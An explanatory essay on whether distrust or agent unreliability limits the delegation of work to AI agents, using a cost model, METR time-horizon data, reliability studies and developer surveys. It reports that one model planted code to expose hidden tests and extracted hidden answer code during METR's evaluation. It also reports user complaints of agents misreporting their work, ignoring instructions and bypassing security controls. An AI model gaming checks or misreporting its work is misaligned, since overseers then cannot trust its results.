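# Does trust or capability limit the delegation of work to AI agents?

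## What would it mean for trust, and not capability, to be the limit?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can carry out a job with many steps and choose most of them itself. Software developers were the first to use agents at scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that in early 2026 programming still made up nearly half of the tool use the company recorded among customers building on its models. Customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a few per cent at most.

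Agents can now carry out long tasks, yet many people and firms supervise them closely or keep the work for themselves. People may trust agents too little, agents may still fail too often, or checking their work may take so long that delegating it saves nothing. These explanations call for different remedies. Training and reassurance would help if the problem is distrust, but reassurance would cause more accidents if agents do fail too often. People use "trust" for all three explanations, so telling them apart requires careful wording.

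### One task, handed over

For example, a programmer at an online shop might need to change how its software rounds sales tax. The job would take her two hours by hand. She could instead describe the change in a paragraph to a coding agent, which would find every place the program calculates tax, edit the files, run the automated tests and write a summary.

*Delegation* means handing a task to an agent together with some freedom to decide how to do it. If she dictated every edit, she would not be delegating. *Autonomy* is how far the agent may proceed without her approval or correction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before each action by default, and *auto-approve* is the setting that lets an agent proceed without asking. *Legibility* is how easily she can see and understand what the agent did, is doing or plans to do. *Verification cost* is the time and effort she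 needs to find out whether its work is acceptable. In this example, that means reading the changed lines and working out the tax on a few orders herself.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, give "delegation" a fuller meaning in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. In their account, good delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, and it needs clear roles and some means of establishing trust. In the tax job, only the authority is transferred. The agent may edit the files, but the programmer answers to the shop if the tax comes out wrong. The question of trust arises because she carries the risk of work she did not do.

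### Trust, and what people mistake for it

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when the outcome is uncertain. *Trustworthiness* is the set of qualities in the agent that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. *Reliance* is what people do, such as accepting the agent's output or letting it act. The programmer may rely on an agent she distrusts because a deadline forces her to, and she may trust one that company policy keeps her from using. Researchers easily confuse trust with reliance when they measure them. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that studies count how often people follow an AI's advice and link that count to both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

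Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation as the public, verifiable record of an agent's past work, and trust as a private threshold that shifts with the context. An agent with an excellent record can still fall short of what the programmer requires before she gives it access to customers' invoices.

On the agent's side, *capability* is what it can accomplish at least some of the time, as measured by tests. *Reliability* is how consistently it succeeds, and how limited and predictable its failures are. A group at Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, break reliability into four parts that they take from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering:

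- consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
- robustness: whether it copes with a reworded request or a faulty tool;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety: how bad its failures are.

Their consistency score can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. For each task, they take the share of attempts that succeed, double it, subtract one and square the result, then average over tasks. Suppose one agent always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth, while another solves each of the five on 80 per cent of attempts. Both succeed 80 per cent of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. A programmer can learn not to give the first agent the fifth task, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way because it is equally likely to fail on any of the five.

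Trust is *appropriate*, or *calibrated*, when it tracks the agent's actual performance on the task. The idea comes from older research on workers who operate automated systems. Benk and Sokol cite a stricter version, which requires that the agent's trustworthiness *cause* the trust. A programmer who trusts an agent because its summaries are confidently worded may turn out to be right, but she would still trust it if its work got worse. *Over-reliance* means accepting an agent's work when it is wrong, or leaving it unchecked when checking would have been worthwhile. *Under-reliance* means rejecting work that the agent did well enough, or withholding work that it would have done well enough.

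### A rule for deciding

The following rule is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Doing the task herself costs the programmer *h* minutes. Delegating costs *c* minutes to instruct and run the agent and *v* minutes to check the result. With probability *p* the work is acceptable and the matter ends there. If it is not, her check catches the failure with probability *d* and she does the job herself after all, at a cost of *h*. Otherwise the failure slips through and causes a loss *L*, also in minutes. So:

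cost of delegating = c + v + (1 − p) × [d × h + (1 − d) × L]

She should delegate when this comes to less than *h*. She cannot see *p*, however, and has to decide on the value she believes.

Suppose the tax change affects only an internal sales report. Making the change by hand takes 120 minutes. Instructing the agent takes 10 minutes and checking its work takes 25. The agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the check catches 80 per cent of failures, and a missed failure takes ten hours to trace and correct. Delegating then takes 78 minutes on average, saving 42. A colleague who believes the agent succeeds only half the time expects delegating to take 143 minutes, so she does the work by hand. She would delegate if she believed the success rate was above about 61 per cent.

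If the same change goes into the program that bills customers, a missed failure means wrong invoices, refunds and a hundred hours of repair. Delegating then takes 294 minutes on average, so someone with an exactly correct belief about the agent should decline to delegate.

| Case | L (minutes) | p | d | Cost of delegating (minutes) | Cheaper than 120 by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report, true success rate | 600 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 78 | Yes |
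| Sales report, as the doubter sees it | 600 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 143 | No |
| Invoices, true success rate | 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 294 | No |
| Invoices, more reliable agent | 6,000 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 100 | Yes |
| Invoices, better check | 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 71 | Yes |

Delegating the invoices is worthwhile if the agent's success rate rises above about 0.93, or if a check of the same length catches 99 per cent of the current agent's failures.

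We can therefore test any case in which someone holds work back by asking whether a corrected belief, a better agent or a better check would change the decision. If correcting the belief would be enough, trust is the limit, as it is for the colleague with the sales report. If a person with accurate beliefs would still decline, the limit is reliability or verification, depending on which could improve enough to change the decision. With the invoices, either could, so the practical question is which is easier to improve.

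A better agent won't change the doubter's decision unless she notices the improvement. If its true success rate rose to 0.95 while she still believed it was 0.5, she would still decline to delegate. A better check could persuade her to delegate even if her belief stayed the same. If it caught every failure, she would expect delegation to take 95 minutes. A way to undo the damage would have a similar effect, because it reduces *L*. The invoice job becomes worth delegating once the loss from a missed failure falls below about 27 hours.

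The same arithmetic shows how too much trust wastes time. A third programmer believes that the agent succeeds 97 per cent of the time on the sales report, so she skips the 25-minute check and expects to spend 28 minutes in all. Her true average is 130 minutes, longer than if she had never used the agent.

The rule makes at least two simplifications that matter later. One is that a check never rejects good work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) fixes a rate of false alarms in its model of error detection, because a checker who rejected everything would catch every error. If the programmer wrongly rejected one acceptable result in ten and redid the job, the sales report would take 88 minutes instead of 78.

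A single *p* also hides differences between tasks. Suppose 0.8 on invoice work is an average of 0.95 on two-thirds of the jobs and 0.5 on the rest. A programmer who can tell the jobs apart delegates only the first group, while one who cannot has to go by the average and delegates nothing. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses a "blind" user in this position, who adopts a system only if its expected benefit over all tasks is at least zero. Firm-wide defaults and subscriptions often put people in this position. The second programmer's problem is one of belief if the agent's failures follow a pattern she has not learned, and one of reliability if they follow no pattern.

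### What checking costs

Other researchers have formalized this choice, and most of them focus more on the check than on the belief. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in form. It tested models on work from 44 occupations and estimated how long an expert would take if they tried the model once, reviewed the result and redid the job if it fell short. The estimate adds the model's running time, the review time, and the full human time multiplied by the chance of failure, which is the same as the rule above with a perfect check.

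In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. At those averages, trying the model first saves time only if it succeeds more than about 28 per cent of the time. GPT-4o (2024) beat the human expert's version in 12.5 per cent of comparisons and would have slowed the experts down. GPT-5 (2025) reached 39 per cent and would have made them 1.12 times as fast. If the time spent on review and redoing failed tasks is left out, GPT-5 looks 90 times as fast as the experts. The researchers acknowledge that their formula ignores the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Graders classed roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

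As success rates climb, review time becomes the limit. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even a flawless model could not have made these experts more than 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still have to read the output. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on regulated firms, argues that the value of delegating a task depends mainly on the ratio of checking cost to production cost. Extracting fields from documents is clearly worth delegating, since a person can compare a field with its source far faster than find it. Where checking costs nearly as much as deciding, as in work that depends on judgement, a tool is not worth using even if it is usually right.

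People also choose how long to check, which the rule above holds fixed at 25 minutes. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory: the chance of having found a mistake after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there. If a 25-minute check of the tax job catches 80 per cent of failures, κ is about 15.5 minutes and catching 99 per cent takes about 72. The best length of check for the invoices is then about 67 minutes, and delegation comes to about 117 minutes in total, against 120 by hand. The programmer was right to decline when the check was short, and she would gain almost nothing from a long one. Finding mistakes faster would help her much more than checking for longer.

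Lijo also uses the formula to derive an error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. The threshold is about 0.85 per cent in an example where κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed defect loses 600. Above that rate, a worker with correct beliefs checks a better model's work for less time, so the work gets faster but the same share of defects gets through. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model is below the threshold takes 352 audited drafts in a row without a failure. These figures depend on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo finds that the logarithmic pattern breaks under other curves. The finding that over-trust makes work faster and worse holds up better. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5 per cent of briefs,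 up from none. The experiment involved no human reviewers.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses both whether to delegate and how hard to check. The worker settles into manual work, delegation with checking, or delegation without checking. In the basic model, the worker's net benefit changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either nothing or everything. A small improvement in the agent or in the worker's skill at checking can therefore switch the worker abruptly from one to the other. Partial delegation reappears when the model includes a penalty that grows faster than the amount delegated. Because small improvements can cause large shifts, a sudden jump in delegation is weak evidence that trust has jumped.

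Their model also separates the worker's losses from the employer's. If the shop bears most of the cost of wrong invoices, the programmer's own *L* is small, and she may sensibly check less than the shop would want, even if her trust is not misplaced. Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. Alone, the clinician agreed with the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 44.7 per cent of cases, and the AI did so in 36.8 per cent. With the AI's help, the clinician reached 39.5 per cent and took about a third less time. Under the model's assumptions, this means the clinician caught only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. One clinician proves little, but the case shows how weak checking can make assisted work less accurate than the clinician's work alone.

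Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to a whole economy. Every task in their model has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify. They write the latter as an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the truth comes out, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, whereas a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. The two costs sort tasks into four zones:

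| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move into the top row, but nothing comparable moves them to the left. Verification depends on experienced people, and people gain experience by doing the routine work that agents take over. Catalini and colleagues conclude that people's limited capacity to verify work will hold back growth more than any shortage of intelligence.

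Catalini and colleagues call this constraint "the scarcity of trust", but they use the phrase to ask whether anyone can verify that an agent acted correctly and know why it did so. Someone with perfectly calibrated trust would face the same constraint, so in the terms used here it is a verification limit. They also predict that where checking costs too much, competition will push firms to use agents unchecked, and hidden errors will accumulate. The result would be over-reliance, with little of the held-back work that prompts the question of trust. The argument is theoretical, and much of its pessimism depends on the premise that neither tools nor other AI systems will make checking cheap fast enough. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools for observing agents would lower the cost. They distrust AI checkers, which may share the blind spots of the agents they check, but the size of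 the penalty they attach to this is an assumption.

### Which tasks run into which limit

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that a delegator should weigh, and several correspond to terms in the rule. Criticality raises *L*. Reversibility lowers it, which is why an agent can safely draft an email that it should not send unasked. Uncertainty affects *p*. Verifiability determines *v* and *d*, and they regard it as decisive for how much trust a task requires. A mathematical proof that a computer can check requires hardly any trust in whoever produced it, while open-ended research requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. They advise splitting a job until someone or something can verify each piece, and delegating no piece before then. They also describe a minimum complexity, below which instructing the agent and checking its work takes more effort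 than the task is worth. In the tax example, instructing and checking take 35 minutes, so no agent, however good, is worth using for a ten-minute fix unless it needs less of both.

The list also includes subjectivity, and there the rule begins to fail, because it depends on there being a fact about whether the work was acceptable. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust makes sense for well-defined problems and that researchers have overextended it to problems whose goals are unsettled. If the shop has not decided how it wants to treat tax on bundled goods, there is no correct value of *p* for the programmer to estimate. She may do better to work out the question with the agent, or to proceed in small steps, than to ask whether she trusts it.

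### Refusals that have nothing to do with performance

Some people would decline to delegate even if the agent never failed and checking took no time. A regulator or client may forbid it, or a contract may keep customer data away from outside systems. The programmer may enjoy this kind of work or want to stay good at it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that delegators should sometimes give people tasks an agent could have done, so that they practice and don't lose their skills.

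Liability fits only partly into *L*. A lawsuit is a loss like any other, but a worker may also object to being held responsible for decisions she cannot really control. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement that puts a person in the chain mainly to absorb the blame. Evidence that the agent is excellent does not address the worker's objection, so a survey that counts all such refusals as "lack of trust" will overstate how many of them better information could reverse.

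### Two readings of the same caution

The case that trust is the limit starts with the claim that models could handle more autonomy than people give them in practice. Anthropic calls this a *deployment overhang*, though it cautions that the test results and usage figures behind the claim are not directly comparable. There are also reasons to expect people's beliefs about agents to lag behind what agents can do. Agents improve quickly, and someone who tried one a year ago may still be deciding based on what she saw then. Tomašev and colleagues observe that people withdraw trust in automation quickly after an unexpected error. Under-reliance also tends to go uncorrected. The colleague who does the sales report by hand loses 42 minutes each time and sees nothing that might change her mind, while the programmer who skips her checks will eventually hear about the errors.

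Those who think the caution is correct point to agents' failures. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability, despite large gains in accuracy. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and many had trouble with reworded requests. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because nobody would be there to catch its failures before they had consequences. The study covered only two benchmarks, with a single software set-up for each, and it also found that recent models break rules less often and judge their own confidence better. Still, a user who has seen an agent succeed at a job and later fail at the same one has good reason to approve its actions one by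 one.

The losses from misjudging an agent also seem to favour caution, up to a point. In Lijo's example, someone who believes an agent is ten times more accurate than it is loses 33.5 minutes a task, including the effects of missed errors, while someone who believes it is ten times less accurate loses about 7 minutes. But this comparison assumes that overly cautious people still delegate and only check too much. People who never delegate lose everything the agent would have saved them.

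If distrust is the limit, people who hold back should find that an agent does better than they expected once they try it on their own work and check the results properly. If their caution is correct, the agent should do about as well as they expected, and the extra freedom other people gave their agents should be causing errors that surface later.

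## How much work can agents do, and how reliably?

The strongest evidence that agents could take on more work comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80 per cent of the time. Both horizons refer to the human's working time, not the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter on the tasks agents complete.

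METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each agent six times on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a task takes a human. The professionals start each task unfamiliar with its context, so a "two-hour task" is one a new hire could do in two hours. The programmer at the online shop needs only two hours for her tax change because she knows the software, but if a contractor needed a day, METR would count it as a day-long task.

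### What a higher success rate costs

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures, called horizons, are normally the length of task that a model completes 50 per cent of the time. Progress has been faster than informed forecasters expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

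Agents can complete only much shorter tasks when they have to succeed 80 per cent of the time rather than 50 per cent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. Requiring the higher success rate therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of more than five for GPT-5 and almost fourteen for Opus 4.6. Faisal cites an extrapolation from METR's chart by the investor Ramez Naam, which implies 80 per cent horizons of roughly 5 hours for Google's models and 11 hours for OpenAI's in late 2026.

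The invoice job was worth delegating only at success rates above about 93 per cent, so even 80 per cent was too low. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve to 93 per cent gives a task length of about six minutes. METR does not publish horizons for very high success rates. It explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

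The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its test suite in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Cotra gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, whose central estimate was by then about 12 hours. The speed of progress is more certain than any model's exact horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Horizon length is also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard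 for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are harder partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
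|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Suppose the tax change takes 50 steps. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step finishes the job correctly only three times in five. To reach the 93 per cent required for the invoices, it can make no more than about 1.5 uncorrected errors per thousand steps. It can do this by making fewer mistakes or by fixing more of them. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps but fixes nine errors out of ten does as well as one that errs on 0.1 per cent and fixes none. Automated tests help because they expose a mistake while the agent can still correct it.

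This can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that the 80 per cent horizon is always about a third of the 50 per cent one, and for GPT-5 it was less than a fifth. The gap is probably wider because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could recognise the tasks in the first group could delegate them with confidence, even though the average success rate for that length was close to 50 per cent.

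### Have newer models become more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested agents' reliability on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance with web browsing and files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request five ways, changed the format of the agents' tools and made tool calls fail at a rate of 20 per cent. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

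Consistency has barely improved. Agents took similar kinds of actions across attempts but in different orders, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can tackle a problem in more ways. Most agents were robust to broken tools and changed formats, and the latest models were modestly better than older ones at handling reworded requests.

Predictability has improved in one respect, in that newer models report confidence closer to their actual success rate. But confidence that is right on average may still not help a programmer choose what to check. If an agent succeeds on 80 jobs in 100 and reports 80 per cent confidence on all of them, she can't tell which 20 to inspect. She needs the agent to report higher confidence on its successes than on its failures, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench,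 but on GAIA it stayed flat and even fell for some of the newest models.

The safety scores rose most clearly, and serious violations of the customer-service rules were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which is a concern for anyone considering delegating invoices. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

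Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been surpassed, and later models may be more consistent. Their longer time horizons don't prove that they are, because a model can extend its horizon by solving new tasks without becoming more consistent on old ones.

### Work that someone has to accept

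Most jobs are messier than METR's original tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work show the difference between what agents can do and what they do reliably. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), looked at where performance is still uneven. In October, without human intervention, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks estimated to take two to four hours and 35 per cent of those estimated to take four to eight, according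 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In March the rates were 23 and 13 per cent.

Those rates imply a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's everyday work. METR's tests suggest a working week, more than ten times as long. The comparison is rough, because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded alone, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate. But Naam's analysis of the companies' internal data also suggests that horizons are shorter on real work than in tests. It puts the 80 per cent horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

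The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Software maintainers also judge whether work is acceptable, since they have to maintain the code they accept. In spring 2026, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reported that maintainers had rejected half of the changes that passed SWE-bench, an older coding benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

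Agents do worst where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, Faisal reports, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gap partly to training, because developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to appear. METR has too few judgement tasks so far to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

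### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent can pass an automatic check without doing the job. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the model had planted code in its trial submissions to reveal hidden tests and had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, so often that its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

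METR believes that the prompts in an evaluation can also affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another. A programmer who wants to know how often her own agent cheats on tests would have to inspect some of the work that passed them.

Cheating affects the delegation rule mainly by lowering *d*, the share of failures that the check catches. If the programmer relies on automated tests and the agent games them, *d* might fall from 80 to 50 per cent. Delegating the sales report would then take 107 minutes instead of 78, which is still less than doing it by hand. Delegating the invoices would take 647 minutes instead of 294.

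### How delegation goes wrong for users

Benchmarks record whether an agent finished a task, but users also care how it did the task and may object to work that passes every test. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (October 2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded those in which it simply could not do the task. They identified 23 kinds of failure by reading a sample by hand and searching further with a language model. A classifier then found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts.

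The most common complaint was that agents kept running without making progress (15.4 per cent of instances). Other common complaints were that agents ignored explicit instructions (13.0 per cent), departed from the expected course of action (11.5 per cent) and misreported what they had done (10.3 per cent). Over the 18 months to June 2026, the group of failures that includes ignored instructions fell from about 31 to 21 per cent of reports, while the share involving wasted time and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as agents follow instructions better, people give them bigger jobs, which leave more room for waste.

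These are shares of complaints, and people post about what annoys or surprises them. To estimate how many users had met each failure, the researchers showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind. The ranking by number of users affected bore no relation to the ranking by complaints. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent defer to them against the evidence, 13 of 17 had seen one express too much confidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. The groups are small, and the figures count people who had ever met a failure, not how often it happens per task.

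Failures may also seem rare because people miss them. Participants rated the most serious failures, including bypassed controls and consequential actions taken without asking, as the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to how people give more weight to risks they read about than to risks they have experienced. Alternatively, people who are less bothered by failures may delegate more and so experience more of them.

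### What is ready to hand over

An agent can be worth trying even if it fails most of the time. If a check catches every failure, delegation saves time on average when instructing the agent and checking its work take less time than the success rate multiplied by the time the job takes by hand. A three-hour job is therefore worth delegating if the programmer can instruct and check in under 83 minutes at a success rate of 46 per cent, or under 45 minutes at 25 per cent. Current agents are good enough for a first attempt at most well-specified software work, including jobs that would take a person days, as long as the programmer can tell from good tests or a quick review whether the result is acceptable.

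Far fewer tasks are ready for an agent to finish without review. The best candidates are short, repeated and easy to undo, and the agent in question should have completed them successfully many times under checks it could not game. An agent can watch a training run alongside existing alarms, but with a success rate of 79 per cent, it should not replace them. Code for a shared project still needs a maintainer's review, since maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. Billing needs a check that catches nearly every error. People should still choose the research direction and design evaluations, although an agent can supply drafts for them to judge.

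## What do surveys show about trust and adoption?

Far more software developers use AI than say they trust it. In its annual survey, Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output. Thirty-three per cent trusted it, including 3 per cent who trusted it highly, and 46 per cent distrusted it. Yet 79 per cent were using AI tools, and 31 per cent were using agents.

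Adoption of agents grew quickly over the following year, which would be unexpected if distrust were keeping people away from them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that when the company repeated its question about agents in late April 2026, with a smaller group of 1,100 people, 59 per cent were using them at work. Daily use had risen from 14 to 37 per cent.

### How use can grow without trust

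Greater trust in agents' accuracy can't easily explain a doubling of use. The April results include no new figure for that trust, and concern about accuracy fell only slightly in a year, from 87 to 82 per cent, though the share who felt it strongly fell from 57 to 47 per cent. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) also reports that concern about security and privacy fell from 81 to 77 per cent. Cost worries eased more, with 38 per cent calling cost a barrier to using agents in April, down from 53 per cent in 2025.

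Software architects were more concerned about accuracy than most other respondents, yet 52 per cent of them used agents every day, compared with 40 per cent of full-stack developers.

In April, 63 per cent of users rarely or never let an agent run without human intervention, and 60 per cent blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Low trust and wide use are compatible under this kind of supervision, since a good check can make an agent worth using even for someone who doubts it, like the colleague with the sales report.

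Distrust did not stop developers from adopting agents, so the claim that trust limits delegation has to be narrower. Distrust may still limit how much developers let agents do unchecked, but these figures can't show whether that caution is mistaken. Developers who approve every step because the agent breaks things give the same answers as those who do it out of habit.

Some survey evidence links distrust of AI with lighter use. In a March 2026 survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI, named by 47 per cent of weekly users and 38 per cent of daily users. This difference may arise because people who trust AI use it more, because using it builds trust, or because some people have work that suits it.

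### Did trust really fall in 2025?

The 2025 figures looked especially bad because trust seemed to have collapsed since the year before. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 43 per cent of respondents trusted AI's accuracy and about 30 per cent distrusted it. The question was worded the same way in both years.

The mix of people answering the trust question probably changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents used AI tools and 37,302 answered the trust question, which suggests that only users saw it. In 2025, 33,244 people answered the trust question, almost as many as the 33,662 who answered whether they used AI at all. So the 2025 figures seem to include the 21.5 per cent of respondents who did not use AI, many of whom presumably had a low opinion of it.

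If every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI, then by a rough calculation about 42 per cent of users trusted it and 31 per cent distrusted it, almost exactly the 2024 figures. That assumption is extreme, since some non-users planned to start soon and some must have been neutral, so trust among users probably did fall. But it fell by less than the published figures imply, and the fall could have been slight.

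Stack Overflow has also described its survey results inconsistently. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) attributes part of the change among students to a neutral option introduced in 2025, but the 2024 survey already had one, and 27 per cent of respondents chose it. ADTmag (2026) notes that the company put trust in 2025 at 33 per cent in the survey results but at 29 per cent in an analysis that described a fall from 40 per cent.

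### Half of developers trust what they can check

In October 2026 the company published its next full survey, with 30,903 responses. It had rewritten the trust question to ask about the output of "AI tools or AI agents", and it offered a set of conditions in place of a scale from trust to distrust. The 14,304 people who answered chose as follows, according to Stack Overflow (2026):

| Answer | Share |
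|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 can't be compared directly because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow added up the four 2026 answers that begin "I trust it", got 87 per cent, and called this a huge increase from 31 per cent in 2025. But a developer could move into the 87 per cent without changing her mind. If she used AI in 2025 but tested its code because it was often wrong, she could have answered "somewhat distrust". In 2026, the answer that would fit her best is "I trust it when I can easily verify the output".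 The new list also has no neutral answer, and its only clearly negative one is for developers who distrust AI for *most* of their work.

The mix of respondents also seems to have changed back. Only 0.5 per cent chose the answer for people who were unsure or did not use AI. Yet Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of respondents used at least one AI tool, so about one in six used none. Most of those people must have skipped the question or never seen it. The baseline of 31 per cent is also puzzling, because it matches neither trust figure the company published for 2025.

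A question that changed less gives more believable results. In 2026, 62 per cent of respondents viewed the use of AI at work favourably, up from 60 per cent in 2025 but below 72 per cent in 2024. It would be strange for trust to nearly triple while approval rose only two points, though the mix of respondents may affect the approval figures too.

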